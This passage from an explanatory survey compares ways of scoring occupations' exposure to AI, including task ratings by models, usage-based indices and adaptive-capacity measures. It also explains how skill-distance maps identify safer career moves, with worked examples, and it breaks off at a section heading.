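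Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) started from abilities. They took ten AI applications that were improving fast, such as translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games, and 52 O\*NET abilities, such as written comprehension. They asked 2,000 Americans on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 200 for each application, whether the application could be used for each ability. The formula is:

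$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}, \qquad E_o = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j\, L_{oj}\, I_{oj}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{oj}\, I_{oj}}$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is how strongly respondents linked application *i* to ability *j*, and *L* and *I* are the ability's prevalence and importance in the occupation. The researchers then standardised the scores, so 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The index links applications to occupations only through abilities. A surgeon and a butcher both need steady hands, so an AI application linked to that ability raises both scores even if it has nothing to do with either job.

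### Rating tasks against a language model

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the rubric that most later work borrows or argues with. They scored 19,265 O\*NET tasks by asking whether AI could at least halve the time that a worker of average expertise needs, with no drop in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Raters had to picture OpenAI's most powerful model of the time, which took in and produced text, could handle 2,000 words of context, and knew nothing of the past year's events. They gave each task a label:

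- **E0:** the model doesn't halve the time, or it lowers the quality. Tasks that need a lot of human contact also go here.
- **E1:** a chat window such as ChatGPT's is enough to halve the time.
- **E2:** the model alone isn't enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be.

A separate label, E3, marked tasks that need the AI to handle images, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in their analysis. They then computed three scores for each occupation from the shares of its tasks with each label:

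$$\alpha = E1, \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \cdot E2, \qquad \gamma = E1 + E2$$

The α score counts only what the model could do alone, while γ (ζ in the 2023 version) also includes everything that extra software might make possible. The β score gives software-dependent tasks half credit, because someone still has to invest in the software. Here is how an invented clerical job would score:

| Task | Label | Status in O\*NET |
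|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to customers | E1 | Supplemental |
| Shorten reports to one page | E1 | Supplemental |
| Correct the wording of notices | E1 | Supplemental |
| Match invoices with orders in the accounting system | E2 | Core |
| Find past transactions in the firm's files | E2 | Core |
| Compile a monthly summary from the firm's records | E2 | Core |
| Copy figures from photographed receipts | E2 (images) | Supplemental |
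| Bank cash and cheques | E0 | Core |
| Sort and deliver post | E0 | Core |
| Receive visitors | E0 | Supplemental |

With equal weights, α is 0.30, β is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50, and γ is 0.70. Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks double weight. The weights then total 15, with 3 on E1 tasks and 7 on E2 tasks, so α falls to 0.20, β to 0.43 and γ to 0.67. If an occupation counts as highly exposed when at least half its work is exposed, this job qualifies under γ but not under α, and it qualifies under β only with equal weights.

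In the real data, importance weights made little difference to the overall findings, but they can matter for a single occupation. Without them, barbers came out as fairly exposed. Based on human ratings, occupations scored an average of 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on γ. The most widely quoted results use β. They put about 80% of US workers in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed.

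Eloundou and colleagues had both people and an early version of GPT-4 rate exposure. The people were the researchers themselves and annotators with experience reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly rated detailed work activities, while GPT-4 rated tasks. Rating activities causes problems because one activity can belong to very different jobs. Casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier does it in person and the merchant entirely by computer.

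People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 for 81% of tasks. But each gave the label to about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between people's and GPT-4's α ratings was 0.22, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for γ. The raters agreed more closely on whether AI could help at all than on whether a chatbot was enough.

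The rubric also leaves out automation by older software and by robots, both of which matter to someone choosing an occupation. Because it covers language models, raters were unsure how to rate tasks that older software could already automate, such as making reservations. With robots left out, the 34 occupations with no exposed tasks are all physical or manual, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics.

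### Re-rating the tasks with newer models

The 2023 scores have stayed in use while AI has improved. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces a series of policy studies that build on them, over a period in which leading models' results on an index of many benchmarks rose by about 26%. It also describes a rerun in which Yin and others gave the original rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and mean exposure diverged 3.6-fold. Lund and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the rubric suits GPT-4, the model it was written for, as well as a sign that AI has improved.

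Newer models can agree closely when they rate tasks with another rubric. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, and its ratings from Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna correlated at 0.90. But models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rewrote the rubric for current AI. Seven openly available models rate each task's exposure to an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own access, but has no special connection to company systems. Each model receives recent news and research passages about the task, along with facts about working conditions, such as how often the job involves talking face to face. It splits the task into two to five subtasks and labels the whole task according to the subtask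 that takes up most of the time, so a long physical examination doesn't count as exposed just because it ends with drafting a quick note.

Six of the seven models gave E1 to more tasks than GPT-4 had in 2023, when its figure was 13.5%. But they gave E2 or E3 to only 12–24% of tasks, against GPT-4's 41%, because they were much less willing to count software that nobody had built. The overall comparison therefore depends on how much credit a researcher gives to E2. Mouchel and colleagues varied the weight from 0 to 1 and counted the US workers in occupations with scores above 0.5:

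| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | 2026 ratings by seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (α) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 (β) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 (γ) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The new ratings classify more workers as exposed than the old ones under α, and fewer under γ. Data can't determine the right weight, because the weight is a judgment about how much a possible future tool should count today. Someone choosing a ten-year career should probably give future tools more weight than someone who needs a job next month.

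Mouchel and colleagues also produced a version that combines the seven models to fit records of what people use Claude for. This raised the score for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86 and lowered the score for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. The seven models are small, however, and the fitting procedure favours the most cautious of them, so low scores may partly reflect that caution.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single label with a simulated work session. A language model simulates a worker doing the task with a chatbot's help. It lists the steps and estimates how long each would take without AI and how much time the chatbot saves. On this measure, chatbots could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. The time estimates are still generated by a model, but a reader can check them step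 by step and see what limits the time saved on a task. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot couldn't reach, both of which an employer can remove without any progress in AI.

### Counting what people use AI for

Raters may misjudge what AI could do, and people may not use AI for the tasks it could do. Measures of observed exposure are therefore based on how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that uses software to match each conversation to an O\*NET task. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes five releases of the index between December 2024 and February 2026, covering models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. The last three releases separate use of the consumer app from requests that companies' own software sends to Claude through its application programming interface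 (API).

Steele and Cruz found that one occupation accounted for 14% of Claude queries in a week of August 2025, while the median occupation accounted for less than 0.01%. These shares are not exposure scores, because they are weak evidence of how much of the work in either occupation AI could do.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory turned the conversations into a score in a 2026 paper on Anthropic's own site. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude, which is about 0.0025% of traffic, and if GPT-4 rated it E1 or E2 in 2023. Its score then depends on how far people hand the task over. Mouchel and colleagues give the formula:

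$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{uses}_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times (0.5 + 0.5\, a_i), \qquad E_o = \frac{\sum_i w_{oi}\, r_i}{\sum_i w_{oi}}$$

The brackets equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. β<sub>i</sub> is the individual task's 2023 score (1 for E1, 0.5 for E2). *a<sub>i</sub>* is the share of automated use, so a task that people always do with Claude's help but never hand over gets 0.5. The weight *w<sub>oi</sub>* is Claude's estimate of the fraction of working time the task takes.

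Suppose that, for the same clerical job, 400 conversations involve drafting replies and 40% of them are automated, which gives that task a score of 0.7. Another 250 involve shortening reports, 20% of them automated, which gives 0.6. Companies' software sends 1,000 requests to match invoices, all automated, which gives 1. Correcting notices scores 0 because its 60 conversations are below the threshold, and the remaining tasks score 0 because nobody uses Claude for them. If all ten tasks take equal time, the job scores 2.3/10, or 0.23, compared with 0.50 on β. If matching invoices takes 30% of the clerk's time and the other tasks share the rest equally, the score rises to 0.40.

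The highest actual score was 75%, for computer programmers, and 30% of workers were in occupations with a score of zero. Claude covered 33% of the work across computer and mathematical occupations, while its potential coverage was 94% by the β score. Some of the gap comes from rules rather than ability. For example, GPT-4 rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic's researchers had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

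A task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023 doesn't count as exposed, however much people use AI for it, unless someone re-rates it. This exclusion has had little effect so far, because 97% of the use that Anthropic observed was in tasks rated E1 or E2, but the effect will grow as AI spreads into work that seemed out of reach in 2023.

Steele and Cruz count tasks even if there is no record of people using AI for them. They assume that AI could do 80% of a task in the most-used group, 70%, 60% or 50% in the next three groups, and 5% of a task with no recorded use, a category that includes 85% of tasks. They then average the result with a similar score from ChatGPT data, which are available only for 41 broad work activities. The percentages are guesses, but they allow the score to reflect what AI could soon do, rather than only what people already use it for.

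Whichever formula researchers use, a platform's records describe its users, and they are an unusual group. Yin and Ogut measure this with the ratio of an occupation's share of conversations to its share of jobs:

$$\psi_{o,p}=\frac{f_p(o)}{f(o)}$$

Yin and Ogut propose dividing an occupation's exposure score by the ratio of its share of conversations in the consumer version of Claude to its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of jobs but generate 32% of conversations, a ratio of about 9. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and generate 0.7% of conversations, a ratio of about 0.08. The adjustment corrects for differences in how much each occupation uses Claude, but not for which tasks its workers use Claude for. It also can't account for work that has already left an occupation. When a firm replaces its clerks with another company's software, the clerks'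 tasks don't appear in Claude's records.

### Telling automated use from complementary use

Anthropic sorts conversations by who does the work, because use that replaces a worker's effort has different implications for a job than use that supports it. Steele and Cruz describe five patterns. Anthropic counts two as automation. In *directive* use, the person hands over a task and Claude completes it, and in a *feedback loop*, Claude does the task with small corrections from the person. Anthropic counts the other three as augmentation, meaning use that complements the worker. In *validation*, the person asks Claude to check their work, in *learning*, they ask for an explanation, and in *iteration*, the person and Claude refine something together. In August 2025, automation made up about 40% of queries in the consumer versions of Claude and 70% of those through the API.

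The labels classify conversations and don't measure their effect on employment. A shop owner who asks Claude to explain value-added tax is learning, so the conversation counts as complementary. But if she used to pay a bookkeeper for that advice, the bookkeeper has lost work. An analyst who gives Claude a tedious table to complete counts as automating the task, but may be better off for it.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) separate the user's goal from the AI's action in about 200,000 US conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. For example, if an office clerk asks how to clear a jammed scanner, the user's goal is to maintain equipment and the AI's action is to give technical instruction. The conversation therefore suggests that AI can assist people who maintain equipment and perform part of the job of people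 who teach others to do so. In 40% of conversations, the goals and actions had no work activity in common.

GPT-4o matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, on average three for the goal and six for the AI's actions. Tomlinson and colleagues then calculated an "applicability score" for each side, here for user goals:

$$a_o^{\text{user}}=\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{oj}$$

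An activity *j* counts if its share of all use, *f<sub>j</sub>*, is at least 0.05%. Its contribution is the product of three numbers: *c<sub>j</sub>*, the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task; *s<sub>j</sub>*, the share in which it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity; and *w<sub>oj</sub>*, the importance of the activity to the occupation. For example, an activity that meets the threshold and has a completion rate of 0.8, a scope share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.08. For AI actions, the weights leave out physical tasks because a chatbot can't do them. The overall score averages the two sides.

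Financial clerks score 0.24 overall and construction workers 0.07. Media and financial occupations score higher for AI actions than for user goals, so people there may be more likely to delegate work to AI. Food preparation occupations score higher for user goals, so AI is more likely to assist workers there. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against reading a high score for AI actions as a forecast of job losses. Cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

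The threshold makes the score less sensitive than a raw count to who uses Copilot, because an activity at 0.06% of use counts as much as one at 6%. But it also makes the level of the scores arbitrary, so they are better for comparing occupations than for estimating how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The matching is also imprecise. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.40 between GPT-4o and human judges and 0.51 among the judges themselves.

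### How old the scores are

The indices still in circulation describe very different generations of AI:

| Index | AI it describes | Newer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | What experts expected of machines in 2013 | Steele and Cruz still compare the original scores in 2026 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Machine learning of about 2018 | Steele and Cruz recalculate the averages from the original ratings |
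| Webb | Inventions in AI patents before 2020 | Steele and Cruz still compare the original scores in 2026 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Ten applications of about 2020 | The same researchers' version for language models, 2023 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | A text-only chatbot of early 2023, plus software built on it | Reruns by Yin and others and by Mouchel and colleagues, 2026 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude in late 2025, with the 2023 ratings as a gate | Anthropic plans to add new usage data |
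| Tomlinson and colleagues | Copilot in 2024 | A follow-up with workplace Copilot data from early 2026 |

Newer products also reuse old scores. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last updated in August 2026, to help people plan careers. BLS staff combined four indices, by Felten, Eloundou, Massenkoff and Tomlinson and their respective colleagues, with a fifth for which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated tasks on a version of Eloundou's rubric. They converted each index into percentile ranks, then took one median across the three indices of what AI could do and another across the two of observed use. A clustering algorithm then sorted 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

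The three indices of potential all describe AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and the records of use date from 2024 and 2025. Percentile ranks also don't show the overall level of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, the ranks and categories would stay the same. BLS therefore warns that "low" is a comparison with other occupations and doesn't mean an occupation is safe from future technology.

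## The case for mapping safer moves from skills and exposure scores

An office clerk can learn from an exposure index that AI could do much of her work, but not what she should do instead. Looking at the least exposed occupations helps little, because her experience is almost irrelevant to stonemasonry or motorcycle repair. Skill distance identifies jobs she could do, but AI could do some of them just as well. By combining the two measures, a researcher can search for jobs that require similar skills and are less exposed.

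The best argument for mapping safer moves with imperfect scores is that people have to make career decisions before economists settle which index is right. A clerk who has lost her job has to apply for something this month, and a careers adviser has to suggest something. Without a map, they rely on job titles, acquaintances and whatever the local college teaches. *Finding Opportunities in Uncertainty*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, reports that workers struggle to find the information they need and experience career navigation as "costly, risky and demoralising". A rough map only has to improve on that. Nesta also reports that University of Edinburgh researchers found that labour-market data of this kind can help unemployed people find work more efficiently.

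Leaving out a good move is also a worse error than suggesting a hopeless one, because an adviser who knows the worker can quickly reject a hopeless suggestion, but nobody can consider a move that never came up. This holds only if people treat the map as a source of suggestions. Someone who pays for a two-year course because an occupation topped the list could end up worse off than with no map.

### The procedure

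The researcher picks an origin *o* and keeps every destination *d* that passes three rules:

$$M(o)=\{\,d:\;\; D_{od}\le D_{\max},\quad E_o-E_d\ge \delta,\quad w_d\ge \lambda\, w_o\,\}$$

*D* is skill distance, *E* is exposure and *w* is pay. The researcher chooses the longest acceptable distance *D*<sub>max</sub>, the smallest worthwhile fall in exposure δ, and the share of current pay λ that the new job must at least match. For each remaining destination, the researcher then lists the worker's shortfall *g* in each skill *j*, using the skill ratings *q*:

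$$g_j=\max(0,\; q_{jd}-q_{jo})$$

Suppose the clerk earns $42,000 and has an exposure score of 0.55. The researcher considers only moves that have a skill distance of at most 0.25, lower exposure by at least 0.15, and offer at least 90% of current pay. The distances are the cosine distances calculated earlier from the clerk's skill ratings, and the exposure scores and pay are invented.

| Destination | Distance | Exposure | Fall in exposure | Pay | Result |
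|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.05 | $46,000 | Dropped |
| Community health worker | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.20 | $48,000 | Kept |
| Dental assistant | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.40 | $45,000 | Kept |

The nearest job would rank first on skill distance alone, but it fails because it is slightly more exposed than the clerk's current job. She needs three more points in caring to become a community health worker, and the same three plus two in manual dexterity to become a dental assistant. Community health work is easier to reach and dental assisting is less exposed, so the choice between them depends on how much training she can take on and how fast she expects AI to improve.

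The list depends on the limits and the distance formula. With a maximum distance of 0.20, the dental assistant drops out. If exposure has to fall by 0.25, the community health worker drops out. With both changes, the clerk has no moves left. Giving caring and dexterity triple weight while keeping the distance limit at 0.25 would leave only the dental assistant.

### How many workers have a way out

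The most detailed public version of this procedure predates ChatGPT. *Mapping Career Causeways* (Kanders, Djumalieva and colleagues, 2020), a Nesta report funded by J.P. Morgan, compared 1,627 European occupations. It averaged four similarity scores, covering essential skills, optional skills, types of work activity, and working conditions such as time spent on the phone.

They based their similarity limit on the idea that moves between jobs in the same narrow group of the official classification should usually be possible. They calculated the average similarity within each group and set the limit one standard deviation below the mean of those averages, at 0.30. A destination also had to require roughly the same education and experience (within one step on O\*NET's five-step scale of "job zones") and pay at least 75% as much as the origin.

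They measured exposure with the averaged ratings by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. An average can hide a single serious obstacle to automation, so they also counted "bottleneck" tasks, those that scored 2 or less out of 5 on at least one of the 23 questions. They classed an occupation as high-risk if it was in the top quarter for average score and the bottom quarter for number of bottleneck tasks. The 217 high-risk occupations were mostly in retail, customer service and office work.

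Based on skills, education and pay alone, the median high-risk occupation had 27 acceptable moves, close to the 30 for other occupations. Excluding high-risk destinations reduced the medians to 15 for high-risk occupations and 26 for others. Cashiers lost 15 of their 16 moves. Only 3% of high-risk occupations, including payroll clerks and library assistants, had no safe move left.

These results are better evidence about which jobs are similar than about which are safe today. The risk ratings date from 2018, before large language models, and they count physical work as a barrier to automation. When Kanders and colleagues stopped counting it as one, 530 occupations lost all their bottleneck tasks. They also assumed that workers have exactly the skills listed for their occupation, and they hadn't yet tested the routes with workers.

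Researchers in Egypt applied a similar procedure to job adverts, and their much gloomier result shows how much the limits matter. Dawoud, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions*, collected 9,978 adverts from three recruitment sites between January and October 2024. A language model extracted the skills from each advert, and software merged near-synonyms such as "Excel" and "MS Excel". The researchers then linked adverts to skills in a network (a "graph") and scored each job by the share of its tasks that generative AI could automate, with most weight on the main tasks. The 2,089 jobs that scored 60% or more counted as high-risk. A move from one advert to another counted as realistic if it met three conditions:

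$$\rho_d<\rho_o,\qquad |N_o\cap N_d|\ge 3,\qquad \frac{|N_o\cap N_d|}{|N_o|}\ge 0.5$$

Here ρ is the automation score and *N* is the set of skills in an advert. The destination must have a lower score than the origin and list at least half of the origin's skills, with a minimum of three. Only 509 of the high-risk adverts, or 24.4%, had such a destination. The criteria do not include pay because the data contain no wages.

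Dawoud and colleagues describe the missing routes for the other 75.6% as a structural feature of the Egyptian labour market. Their own sensitivity tests count against this:

| Skills that must match | Share of origin's skills that must match | High-risk adverts with a route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No minimum | 61.3% |
| 3 | 40% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 50% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 8.7% |

Estimates of how many jobs offer a safer move range from most to hardly any, depending on cutoffs that no one has checked against real job changes. Employers also don't list everything a job involves, so two similar jobs may share few listed skills.

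The rule can also be too generous, because it counts the skills a worker keeps but not those she has to learn. Under this rule, a data-entry clerk can become an administrative manager because the two adverts share five skills, even though she would have to learn 35 others. The route counts cannot show which destinations are easiest to reach, because one table gives no destination more than 100 routes and another gives ten destinations more than 400 each.

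Neither Nesta's map nor the Egyptian one includes worker numbers or future hiring in the destination occupations. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, tried to account for both in the United States. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over the next decade automation could cut demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while growth could add more than 40 million. Much of the shift would happen within occupations, but about 11 million people, or 7% of employees, might have to change occupation. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate and how automation affects demand for labour.

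They grade each route on four conditions: demand for the destination, the share of its required skills the worker already has, whether pay holds up, and how long any legally required credentials take to get. In effect, a demand forecast replaces the exposure rule. The forecast is closer to what a job seeker needs to know, but it adds another layer of assumptions. About one in seven of the workers who have to move would have a "direct" route, with little or no retraining and no loss of income. Almost half would have only an "unpaved" one, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials.

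Ramírez and colleagues describe their figures as model output, not measurements. McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because it advises companies on adopting AI and reorganising their staff, and a forecast of a vast but manageable upheaval helps sell that advice. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to pay more attention to the range than to the headline figure.

The figures of one in seven American workers, a quarter of Egyptian adverts and 97% of Nesta's high-risk occupations can't be compared directly. Nesta counts occupations with at least one acceptable move, while McKinsey counts workers whose move would be easy. A worker could well be in one of Nesta's 97% of occupations without being among McKinsey's one in seven.

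### Which jobs come out as safer

A simpler kind of map leaves out the origin and sorts all jobs by pay and exposure. Steele and Cruz did this for 863 US jobs, to help students and career changers and the people who advise them. Because exposure indices disagree, they averaged five of them, including their own, so that no single set of assumptions would decide the result. They then split the jobs at the median for exposure and again at the median for 2022 pay. These fields are typical of the four groups:

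| | Lower exposure | Higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher pay** | Healthcare practice, such as nursing and pharmacy; skilled trades such as plumbing | Management, finance, computing, engineering, law, education |
| **Lower pay** | Healthcare support, such as nursing aides | Office and administrative work |

Healthcare practice had the most jobs that combine higher pay with lower exposure. By level of preparation, these jobs were most common where workers typically need a two-year associate's degree or a skilled trade. Bachelor's-level jobs had the highest average exposure. Steele and Cruz suggest that people who like change may prefer the well-paid, exposed fields, where the mix of tasks will probably shift, and they don't advise everyone to choose low exposure.

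Averaging helps only to the extent that the indices make different mistakes. Three of the five describe AI from 2020 or earlier, so those three may all understate what AI can do now. The map also doesn't show how much the skills for different jobs differ, so an office clerk and a laboratory technician get the same advice. Pharmacy is a good suggestion for a 17-year-old, but a 50-year-old clerk needs to know which of the safer jobs she could move into.

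For many workers the safer jobs are a step up in pay, which makes them harder to enter. Ramírez and colleagues expect about 60% of growing employment to be in the top two fifths of the pay scale, largely in healthcare, construction and management. They expect more than 70% of declining employment to be in the bottom two fifths. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. Some of these requirements are set by law, but others are only employers' preferences, which employers could drop themselves.

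Where a new job leads also matters. Kanders and colleagues found nearly 20 safe moves for hotel concierges, who earned about £19,000. Hotel porter was a close match, with a similarity of 0.60, and paid £21,000. But porters had only two safe moves of their own, so a concierge who became one could get stuck. Social security officers had a similarity of only 0.33, but they earned £28,700 and had 11 safe moves. Ranking jobs by similarity alone would put the porter's job ahead of the officer's.

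### When the nearest jobs are exposed too

The clerk's nearest job failed the exposure rule, and critics of these maps would say that this usually happens. In Nesta's data, about a third of the moves that were feasible for high-risk workers, given their skills, education and pay, led to another high-risk occupation. Among the closest moves, with a similarity of at least 0.40, the share was half. A third of high-risk occupations had no close move to a safer one, and most of these were clerical and business jobs, such as accounting assistant. If workers can't easily move to safer jobs, a map that combines skills and exposure may have little to offer the people who need it most.

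Exposure to AI is much more strongly correlated with some skills than with others. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) compared the importance of each O\*NET skill with observed exposure, measured from use of Claude, across 744 occupations. Exposure was higher where programming (a correlation of 0.46), reading comprehension (0.37) and writing (0.37) mattered more, and lower where operating equipment did (−0.46). For a clerk whose main strengths are reading and writing, most occupations that need similar skills are therefore exposed.

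These correlations also leave room for exceptions. A correlation of 0.37 means that the importance of writing accounts for only about 14% of the variation in exposure, so some jobs that need a lot of writing are much less exposed than others. The mappers reply that a search can find these exceptions if it allows a large enough distance between jobs. With a maximum distance of 0.15, the office clerk's only option is claims work, which doesn't meet the exposure requirement. With a maximum of 0.25, she has two safer options.

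In Nesta's data, a third of the safer moves for high-risk workers were into a different broad sector, for example from sales into business administration. Such moves are harder because workers lack contacts in the new field and employers may not recognise their skills. Kanders and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Bechichi and others that workers in most high-risk occupations would need more than six months of retraining to reach a good, safer job, and that workers in about a fifth of these occupations would need more than a year.

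The mappers also propose bridging skills, which bring several safer jobs within reach at once. If a course raised the clerk's caring rating from 1 to 3, her distance would fall from 0.18 to 0.06 for community health work and from 0.23 to 0.13 for dental assisting, so both jobs would pass even the limit of 0.15. Kanders and colleagues simulated such training by adding 100 general skills, one at a time, to the profile of each high-risk occupation. Managing staff opened an average of 3.2 new safe moves, and managing budgets opened 3.0. The benefit depended on the starting occupation. Managing budgets opened about four moves for business and administration workers and 1.5 for those in arts and media.

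The simulation makes bridging look easier than it is. It only has to add "manage staff" to a database entry, but a worker may need years to learn the skill and persuade an employer that they have it. For the hotel concierge, this skill opened 11 moves, eight of them to jobs with "manager" in the title, and there are far fewer manager jobs than people who might want one.

The Egyptian data also suggest that one course is rarely enough. Dawoud and colleagues found that process improvement was the skill workers most often lacked, in 708 of 4,534 realistic moves. They argue that training in it could open more safe destinations than any other single course, but in their five worked examples, the worker lacks between 8 and 35 skills.

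## The case for measuring how adaptable workers are

Anyone who retrains for an occupation on a map of safer moves is betting that today's exposure scores will hold. Some researchers doubt that anyone can make that bet well yet, and would rather measure how well workers could cope with losing a job, wherever they go next. Lund and colleagues call this a shift from prediction to preparedness. They borrow the idea from risk governance, where resilience means building up whatever helps people through a shock without first forecasting it. Savings, for example, help an office clerk whether AI takes over her work in 2027 or 2035, and whether she moves to a dental practice or a school.

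Adaptability covers the parts of the formula for a move's value that depend on the worker. Transferable skills lower the cost of moving, and savings help pay it. Having more jobs nearby raises the chance of finding one, and a younger worker has more years to recover the cost.

### How the index works

Manning and Aguirre used this idea to build an adaptive capacity index for 356 US occupations, which cover 95.9% of the workforce. The index combines savings, age, local job density and skill transferability.

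Manning and Aguirre measure savings by the median worker's net liquid wealth, which excludes equity in homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt. They take its logarithm, so going from $1,000 to $10,000 counts as much as going from $10,000 to $100,000. Savings pay for a longer job search, but they may not lead to a better job. Manning and Aguirre cite Card and others, who found that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened people's searches without raising their next wage much. They measure age by the share of workers who are 55 or older, which counts against an occupation because older workers are less likely to retrain, relocate or find new work.

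Local job density is the average number of workers per square mile, again in logarithms, across the urban areas where the occupation's workers are. It counts jobs of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many a particular worker could do.

Skill transferability does try to measure that:

$$T_o=\frac{\sum_d n_d\,(1+g_d)\,\text{sim}_{od}}{\sum_d n_d\,(1+g_d)}$$

Here *n<sub>d</sub>* is the number of jobs in destination *d*, *g<sub>d</sub>* is its growth from 2024 to 2034 as projected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two occupations' O\*NET skills and work activities, after conversion to percentiles. Using the percentile distances calculated earlier for the office clerk, and invented job numbers, an economy with only three destinations would look like this:

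| Destination | Similarity | Jobs | Projected growth | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 0.98 | 300,000 | −5% | 285,000 |
| Community health worker | 0.72 | 100,000 | 10% | 110,000 |
| Dental assistant | 0.63 | 400,000 | 8% | 432,000 |

The weighted average is 0.76, and it would be 0.77 without the growth projections, so the size of an occupation matters far more than whether it is growing. The formula also averages over the whole economy, although a displaced worker needs only one good job. An occupation that is very similar to a few others and unlike the rest can score below one that is moderately similar to everything.

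To combine the components, Manning and Aguirre pull in extreme values, standardise each component, and average the four with equal weights:

$$A_o=\text{percentile rank of}\;\; \tfrac14\left(z_{\text{wealth}}+z_{\text{transferability}}+z_{\text{density}}-z_{\text{55+}}\right)$$

A score of 75 means that the average worker in the occupation is better placed to adapt than 75% of US workers. Because the score is an average, a strength in one component can offset a weakness in another. The score also depends on where workers live, so payroll clerks who moved to Manhattan would score higher even if their skills stayed the same.

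### Who comes out as adaptable

Manning and Aguirre set the index beside the 2023 β scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Adaptive capacity and exposure have a correlation of 0.50, so on average the workers most exposed to AI are also better equipped to move. Of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for capacity. The differences within the highly exposed group are large:

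| Occupation | Exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56 | 99 | 646,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54 | 30 | 229,000 |
| Office clerks, general | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

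This is the strongest result in favour of the approach. Office clerks and financial analysts have the same exposure score, so a government that had only that score would have no reason to help one before the other. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a shorter account for Brookings by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), adds that 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women. The 6.1 million make up the largest share of local jobs in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many administrators.

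The estimate of 6.1 million vulnerable workers is less certain than the finding that most of them do clerical and administrative work. Office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents make up 3.8 million of the group, and they score between 22 and 24, just under the cutoff of 25. A small change in the method could therefore move most of the group above the cutoff. Another version of the index, which Manning and Aguirre published as a book chapter, covers 300 occupations and puts the vulnerable group at 3.3 million, or 2.5% of the workforce. That group also consists mainly of clerical and administrative workers.

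Skill transferability also accounts for only about a fifth of the 0.50 correlation between exposure and adaptability, while wealth accounts for about half. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with wealth, 0.43 with density, 0.23 with skill transferability and 0.15 with the share of older workers. Adding the first three and subtracting the fourth, since a larger share of older workers lowers the adaptability score, gives 1.10. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the four combined scores, about 2.19, gives 0.50. Exposed professionals look adaptable mostly because they have savings and work in big cities, which would help them through a long job search but wouldn't make their skills more useful in a different occupation.

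### What the index leaves out

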